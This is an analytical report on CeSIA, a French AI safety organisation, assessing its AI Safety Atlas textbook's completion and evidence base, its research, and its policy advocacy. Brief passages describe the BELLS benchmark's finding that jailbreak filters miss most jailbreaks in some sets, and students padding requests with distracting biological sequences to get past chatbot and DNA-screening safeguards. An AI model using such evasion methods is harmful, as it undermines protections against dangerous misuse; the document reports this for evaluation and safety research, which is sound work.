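Unlike most of the courses, AI Safety Collab has published completion rates. It reported 63% for earlier rounds when it advertised the summer 2025 course, and ENAIS and colleagues reported 54% for "recent cohorts" in December 2025. The 63% matches a single German round, in which 38 of the 60 people who attended at least once finished. Those 38 were 46% of the 82 people accepted.

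Over the same months, the satisfaction score in these advertisements rose from 8.9 to 9.5 out of 10. People who quit a course rarely fill in the final survey, so the average can rise as more dissatisfied participants leave. In the two German rounds, 18 of 63 and 8 of 60 participants answered the survey.

Attendance in the first German round fell from about 90% to 40% by the eighth week, and in the second from 78% to 48%. That is better than the AISF groups Grey remembered, which kept 17 to 30% of their members. Survey respondents spent 135 to 145 minutes a week preparing, within the advertised two to three hours, whereas AISF students had complained about reading times. But the German course had different organisers and students, some of whom were on a governance track, so the improvement may have little to do with the book.

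Nobody seems to have published a test of what students learned from the Atlas. AIS Collab Germany recommended final quizzes or exams and a survey three months after the course. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, asks participants to rate their own skills at the start and end. The Atlas team could easily do the same, although people who have just finished a course may feel more competent without being so. Website analytics could also show where readers stop in each chapter, but CeSIA has published only the projection.

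Evidence on careers is just as limited. ML4Good lists the UK AI Safety Institute and the European Commission among its alumni's employers, but doesn't say how many alumni work there or what share of participants they make up. In Germany, about a quarter of respondents planned a career in AI safety, which in the second round meant two people. Even good career data would mostly measure the effect of the courses as a whole, and an intensive ten-day camp probably changes people's plans more than the book it assigns.

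To find out what the Atlas itself adds, someone would have to compare it with other readings in otherwise identical courses. AI Safety Collab is well placed to do this because it centrally assigns hundreds of people to discussion groups. It could randomly give half the groups the Atlas and the other half BlueDot's readings on the same topics, with the same reading time and discussion plans. Someone who wrote neither text would set a test, which participants would take before the course, at the end and three months later. The results would have to include everyone assigned to a group, because otherwise a text that drove weaker students away would look better than it was. The summer 2025 round used both texts, but for different subjects, and participants chose their own track.

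A trial with a round of 236 people could detect only large effects. With half in each arm and completion near 54%, completion rates would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by more if members of a group tend to stay or leave together. Comparing test scores could detect a gap of a little under 0.4 standard deviations, but only if nearly everyone took the test. In the two German rounds, 26 of 123 participants filled in the final survey.

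## CeSIA's research and advocacy, and the textbook's part in them

CeSIA wanted from the start to do more than teach. In late 2024, it wrote that AI safety was fundamentally a coordination problem, and that even good technical solutions would be of little use if policymakers and the public did not understand the risks. Its strategy combined teaching, technical research, public outreach and work with governments.

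CeSIA expected these activities to support each other. Courses would find and train talented people. Research would give the organisation practical expertise, which would make officials more likely to take its recommendations seriously. Outreach would reach the same officials indirectly, through their families and colleagues. The caption to a CeSIA diagram of the plan lists the activities in order, starting with education and ending with "finally policy advocacy".

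### BELLS and the YouTube videos

CeSIA's main research project in 2024 was BELLS, a benchmark for the filters that companies put around language models to detect dangerous requests and answers. BELLS tests whether these filters work, including on attacks their developers did not anticipate, while most safety tests evaluate the model itself. Diego Dorn, Alexandre Variengien, Segerie and Vincent Corruble presented it at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

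The best-known attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. According to CeSIA, every filter in the test detected less than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one set. This is each filter's worst result rather than its average, but attackers can look for the jailbreaks a filter handles worst. Detection rates need to be read alongside false alarms, since a filter that blocked everything would catch every jailbreak.

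CeSIA was open about wanting research that it could use in discussions of AI risk. It wrote that such work could create "new narratives", and that the BELLS narrative was that evaluations and safeguards "are not ready yet". An organisation that chooses projects partly for their message has less reason to look for results that would weaken that message. This doesn't make the BELLS result wrong, and other researchers can test the same filters. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, included BELLS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which made it easier for officials to find. This is some evidence that research can help an organisation reach policymakers, though a catalogue entry doesn't show that any regulator has used the benchmark.

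Public outreach can make far more people aware of AI risks than a textbook can. CeSIA worked with, advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month. CeSIA estimated that it had reached almost 10% of the people in France who use YouTube. That estimate assumes every view came from a different person in France, but many French speakers live elsewhere. Still, the video had about 400 times as many views as the Atlas has projected independent readers in a year.

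### The Paris summit and the EU's Code of Practice

CeSIA spent much of its first year preparing for the international AI Action Summit that France hosted in February 2025. It held round tables with the French data-protection and cybersecurity agencies, the national laboratory that was due to set up France's AI evaluation body, and companies such as Mistral AI. It also responded to the summit's expert consultation, and the final report cites its contribution 11 times.

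The best-known event was the Paris AI Safety Symposium, with talks by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and by Dan Nechita, who led technical negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Segerie lists it under the summit in a 2026 CV, but it apparently took place four months earlier, in October 2024. CeSIA has variously said that it "organized" the symposium and that it co-organised it. Sorbonne Université credits Corruble, the professor who advises the Atlas, with organising it and lists CeSIA as one of three supporters.

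The summit did not go as CeSIA had hoped. President Emmanuel Macron announced there that France and Europe would "accelerate", and CeSIA later complained that governments had made no significant progress on coordinating their response to the risks.

CeSIA seems to have had more influence on the Code of Practice, which spells out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act. Segerie writes that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting and that the final draft includes some of its recommendations "verbatim". That would be direct evidence of influence, but Segerie doesn't identify the passages. Checking the claim would require comparing CeSIA's submissions with the final text and finding out whether other contributors had asked for the same things.

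Segerie, CeSIA's director, now has an official role under the code. From 2026 to 2028, a consortium that includes Segerie and three research organisations, Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, is evaluating the risk that AI systems manipulate people. Segerie does the risk modelling, which means working out how such harm could happen and how likely it is. This is the clearest case of technical expertise leading to a place in the policy process, as the 2024 plan said it would.

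### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA had been arguing for red lines since 2024, when it published an op-ed about them with Bengio's support. It also reported that everyone on the panel at the Sorbonne symposium was interested in them. CeSIA initiated and coordinated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa presented at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Bengio also raised the call at the Security Council.

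In the CV, Segerie counts more than 200 signatories, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state. In a May 2026 hiring announcement, CeSIA also counts 12 laureates, but 11 former heads of state. Another may have signed in the meantime, or one count may include a former prime minister whom the other leaves out. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as individuals.

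In early 2026 CeSIA tried to turn the call into something more specific, through three workshops:

| Place | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi, February | Officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO | Which AI risks are unacceptable and how to govern them |
| UNESCO in Paris, February | International participants and OECD representatives | Political obstacles to red lines |
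| London, March | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers | Comparing the companies' risk thresholds |

Segerie's list for New Delhi has no officials from the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. The workshop took place alongside the fourth international AI summit, whose final declaration contained only voluntary commitments. In its newsletter about the summit, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* (Seven Chakras and Zero Constraint for AI), CeSIA counted 15 uses of the word "voluntary". It contrasted this with recent remarks by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all in favour of some international oversight. CeSIA proposed an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set common limits and check that developers kept to them. The US government had already said it totally rejected global governance of AI.

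The call therefore brought CeSIA attention and access, but nobody can trace an agreement to it. CeSIA also pointed out that 145 professors in Germany had demanded binding rules and red lines in a statement that "echoed" its own. The professors may have got the idea from the call, but many other people were making the same argument by then.

### The OpinionWay poll

In May 2026 CeSIA published results from a poll of French attitudes to AI that it had commissioned from the polling company OpinionWay. According to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* (Only 8% of French people want to accelerate AI):

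- 8% wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, and 42% wanted to slow it greatly or pause it temporarily.
- 62% thought AI should be oriented above all towards "safety, rights and ethics", and 21% towards "performance and innovation".
- 78% were worried that AI could help people design chemical or biological weapons, and 75% feared losing control of some AI systems.
- Nearly 80% supported agreements between countries to prohibit uses and abilities of AI that endanger people's lives or basic rights.

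CeSIA's article leaves out the sample size, survey dates and full questions. With a typical sample of about 1,000 people, the 42% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 42%. The wording matters more, because people who choose "safety, rights and ethics" over "performance and innovation" haven't been told what they would give up, such as jobs, cheaper services or better medical tools. It is also easy to support banning things that threaten human life before anyone has said which systems the ban would cover.

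CeSIA overstated the poll's findings when it wrote that accelerated development was uniting everyone against it. The 8% and the 42% add up to half of the respondents. The other half may have wanted a slight slowdown or the current pace, or had no opinion. The poll is good evidence that few French people want faster development, but it doesn't show majority support for a pause or a sharp slowdown.

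### From four activities to three policy tracks

When CeSIA introduced itself, it said it might narrow its focus. It then moved towards policy, although Florent Berthet, its head of operations, had been most confident about field-building.

The change shows in how CeSIA described itself to newsletter readers. In *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* (Who benefits from simplifying the rules?), from late 2025, it called itself a non-profit for training, research and information. A few months later, in the New Delhi newsletter, it called itself a centre of expertise and an independent think tank working to prevent major AI risks. It still listed research and training, and added policy analysis and strategic recommendations.

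Segerie's CV describes a team of seven with three strategic tracks, all in policy: France, including its influence in the G7; Europe, where the work is on implementing the AI Act; and international work on red lines. The CV lists the Atlas after these tracks, separately from them, and gives the Turing Seminar its own entry. So Segerie was still teaching, but education was no longer one of CeSIA's strategic tracks.

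In its May 2026 announcement, CeSIA says it wants to "build the institutional capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones" over the following 18 months, until about November 2027. It lists four requirements: technical definitions of risk thresholds, evaluations that don't depend on the companies' goodwill, disclosure required by law, and international coordination so that a cautious company doesn't lose to its competitors. CeSIA doesn't mention education in the announcement, and the three vacancies were for a head of communications, a head of policy analysis and an operations manager.

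CeSIA supported the goal with an analogy to the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2005 paper, the economist Raghuram Rajan warned central bankers that new financial products had made the system more dangerous, and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite". Three years later several large banks collapsed. CeSIA argues that the weaknesses were visible beforehand: supervision was partly voluntary, banks used their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, and rating agencies took money from the firms whose products they rated.

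The analogy can't show that the warnings about AI are right, because it is easy to find a warning that came true after a crisis. It is more useful as an argument about who should measure risk. Banks had capital requirements, but these gave little protection when banks could calculate their own risk. A binding AI law would have the same weakness if companies ran all the tests themselves. Even independent testers can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as Grey and Segerie acknowledged in their evaluations paper, so a legal threshold would need a rule for inconclusive tests.

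Since then, CeSIA has stayed focused on enforcement. In a July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures* (Fasten your seat belts), it discussed an open letter sent to the president of the European Commission on 9 July. CeSIA asked whether the Commission would use the power it would have from 2 August to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. CeSIA does not seem to have announced any comparable goal for its teaching.

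The shift towards policy came partly from CeSIA having less teaching to run, since it had handed over the bootcamps and finished a first full version of the textbook. That left more time for policy even if CeSIA valued education as much as before. But updating the Atlas takes hundreds of hours a year, and an organisation with a deadline for changing the law may find it hard to spare them.

### The textbook's links to the advocacy

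The clearest connection between the book and CeSIA's policy work is a tutorial at Sorbonne University on the morning of the October 2024 symposium. CeSIA based it on the first chapters of the Atlas and offered it mainly to young researchers, though journalists and the general public could also register. Grey and Segerie both discussed when AI might reach human level, Grey covered the risks, and Segerie covered possible solutions. Charles Martinet, the head of policy, spoke about governance for the last 15 minutes. The tutorial sold out, and participants could hear Bengio, Russell and Nechita in the afternoon.

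Martinet is also a contributing author of the book, and has written with Segerie and Bengio on how several countries could develop advanced AI together. Some of the people who teach with the Atlas also support the campaign. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists the directors of ML4Good and of the European Network for AI Safety among the initial signatories, along with Fabien Roger, the book's scientific adviser. Markov Grey signed as "Author, AI Safety Atlas". Grey has publicly supported red lines, but that doesn't make Grey responsible for CeSIA's other positions, such as its reading of the poll or its demands on the Commission.

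In the 2025 request on Manifund, the team wrote that the Atlas would speed up the training of researchers, help policymakers understand technical concepts and move the "Overton window", the range of ideas considered acceptable in public debate. The first two aims are ordinary for a textbook, but the third is political because it assumes that public opinion should move in a particular direction.

Nobody has shown that the book has achieved either of the policy aims. The team measured students' ratings, not whether officials read the book or changed their minds. CeSIA's contributions to the Code of Practice could have drawn on research done for the Atlas, but they could equally have come from CeSIA's policy staff. Segerie writes that alumni of ML4Good and CeSIA now work at the EU AI Office, which fits the plan to train people who later shape policy. But those alumni went through a whole programme,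 and some may have attended before the textbook existed. The shared signatures aren't evidence of the book's influence either, since people who run AI safety courses would probably have supported the call anyway.

### Can a campaigning organisation publish a balanced textbook?

CeSIA has a declared interest in readers concluding that advanced AI is dangerous and needs binding rules. It could influence the book without stating anything false, by choosing which studies to include, how much space to give sceptics and which caveats to leave out.

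Alejandro Acelas, the bootcamp organiser who found caveats missing from a talk on the risks chapter, also did not want the talk to be participants' only perspective on the future of AI. He thought it was clear and a good introduction to the risks, and he would rather have it at ML4Good than not, but he thought students needed to hear about more than the risks.

The missing caveats matter because CeSIA relies heavily on demonstrations to make its case. In 2024 it wrote that it preferred to show people failures that researchers had already demonstrated and to avoid theoretical arguments. This is a sensible way to talk to newcomers, but a student who later learns that one demonstration was weaker than it sounded may start to doubt the others.

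Grey and Segerie addressed only some of these points in the risks paper they released later in 2025. The main text still reports that students with no biology background used chatbots to find potential pandemic pathogens and ways to make them. A footnote adds that the students had heard experts discuss the subject and that making a pathogen would still take laboratory skills. The footnote doesn't mention the errors in the chatbots' plans, which were Acelas's main objection.

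The footnote also describes participants adding distracting biological sequences to get past the chatbots' safeguards. Acelas had mentioned this trick in connection with the 1918 flu study, where it fooled the companies that screen DNA orders. The authors seem to have attached part of the correction to the wrong study. In their account of the flu study, they call the evasion techniques "simple" and leave out the expert's advice.

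The same section is fairer on whether AI models raise the risk of biological weapons, and gives readers much of the evidence they would need to disagree with Grey and Segerie. They report that a US government commission found no meaningful increase in this risk from AI models as of late 2024, compared with what people could already find online. They argue that this may not last, because experts had expected AI to match top virology teams only after 2030 and it did so years earlier. They also warn that the tests behind this comparison miss many real-world difficulties.

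Their treatment of existential risk is less even. They acknowledge "a lot of disagreement" about which problems are biggest, and an appendix lists 12 well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These range from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The authors explain that the estimates use different definitions and often have no time limit. But ten of the 12 are at 10% or more and the other two are practically zero, so readers might conclude that people either take the risk very seriously or dismiss it. For AI researchers in general, the authors give the mean answer from a 2023 survey, 14.4%, but not the median, which a few very high answers would affect much less.

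The appendix also gives the sceptics' estimates without their reasons. For example, it reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01% but doesn't explain why.

On policy, the paper is close to CeSIA's position. Its section on collective action covers safety measures that everyone agrees would help but that competition and mistrust prevent. This is a real problem, and the authors note that AI is harder to govern than ozone-depleting chemicals, which countries did manage to phase out. But assuming agreement on a measure leaves out the hardest political question, since most disputes about AI rules are over whether a particular rule would work and whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. The best place to look for slant in the book is the governance chapter, which overlaps most with CeSIA's campaign, since CeSIA's views on treaties hardly matter in a chapter on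 a technical subject like interpretability.

There is no obvious alternative textbook from an organisation that takes no position on AI risk, since people who spend years writing about a risk usually think it is serious. The Center for AI Safety, which published Hendrycks's book, also organised the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Atlas also has a possible conflict of interest in the other direction, because its scientific adviser works for Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies it describes.

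The project's best answer is that anyone can check and correct the text, which is open-source and cites its sources. Reviewers can also comment on individual lines. When Acelas sent his criticism privately, Segerie encouraged him to post it on the team's fundraising page.

This kind of openness works well for mistakes that readers notice, but most of the people who comment are students and organisers who already chose an AI safety course. They are likely to spot a confusing paragraph, but less likely to notice that an argument they have never heard is missing. The team could ask a few informed sceptics to review the risks and governance chapters, and publish their comments with the authors' replies. It could also ask on its feedback forms whether a chapter treats opposing views fairly, which the ratings it described in 2025 did not cover.
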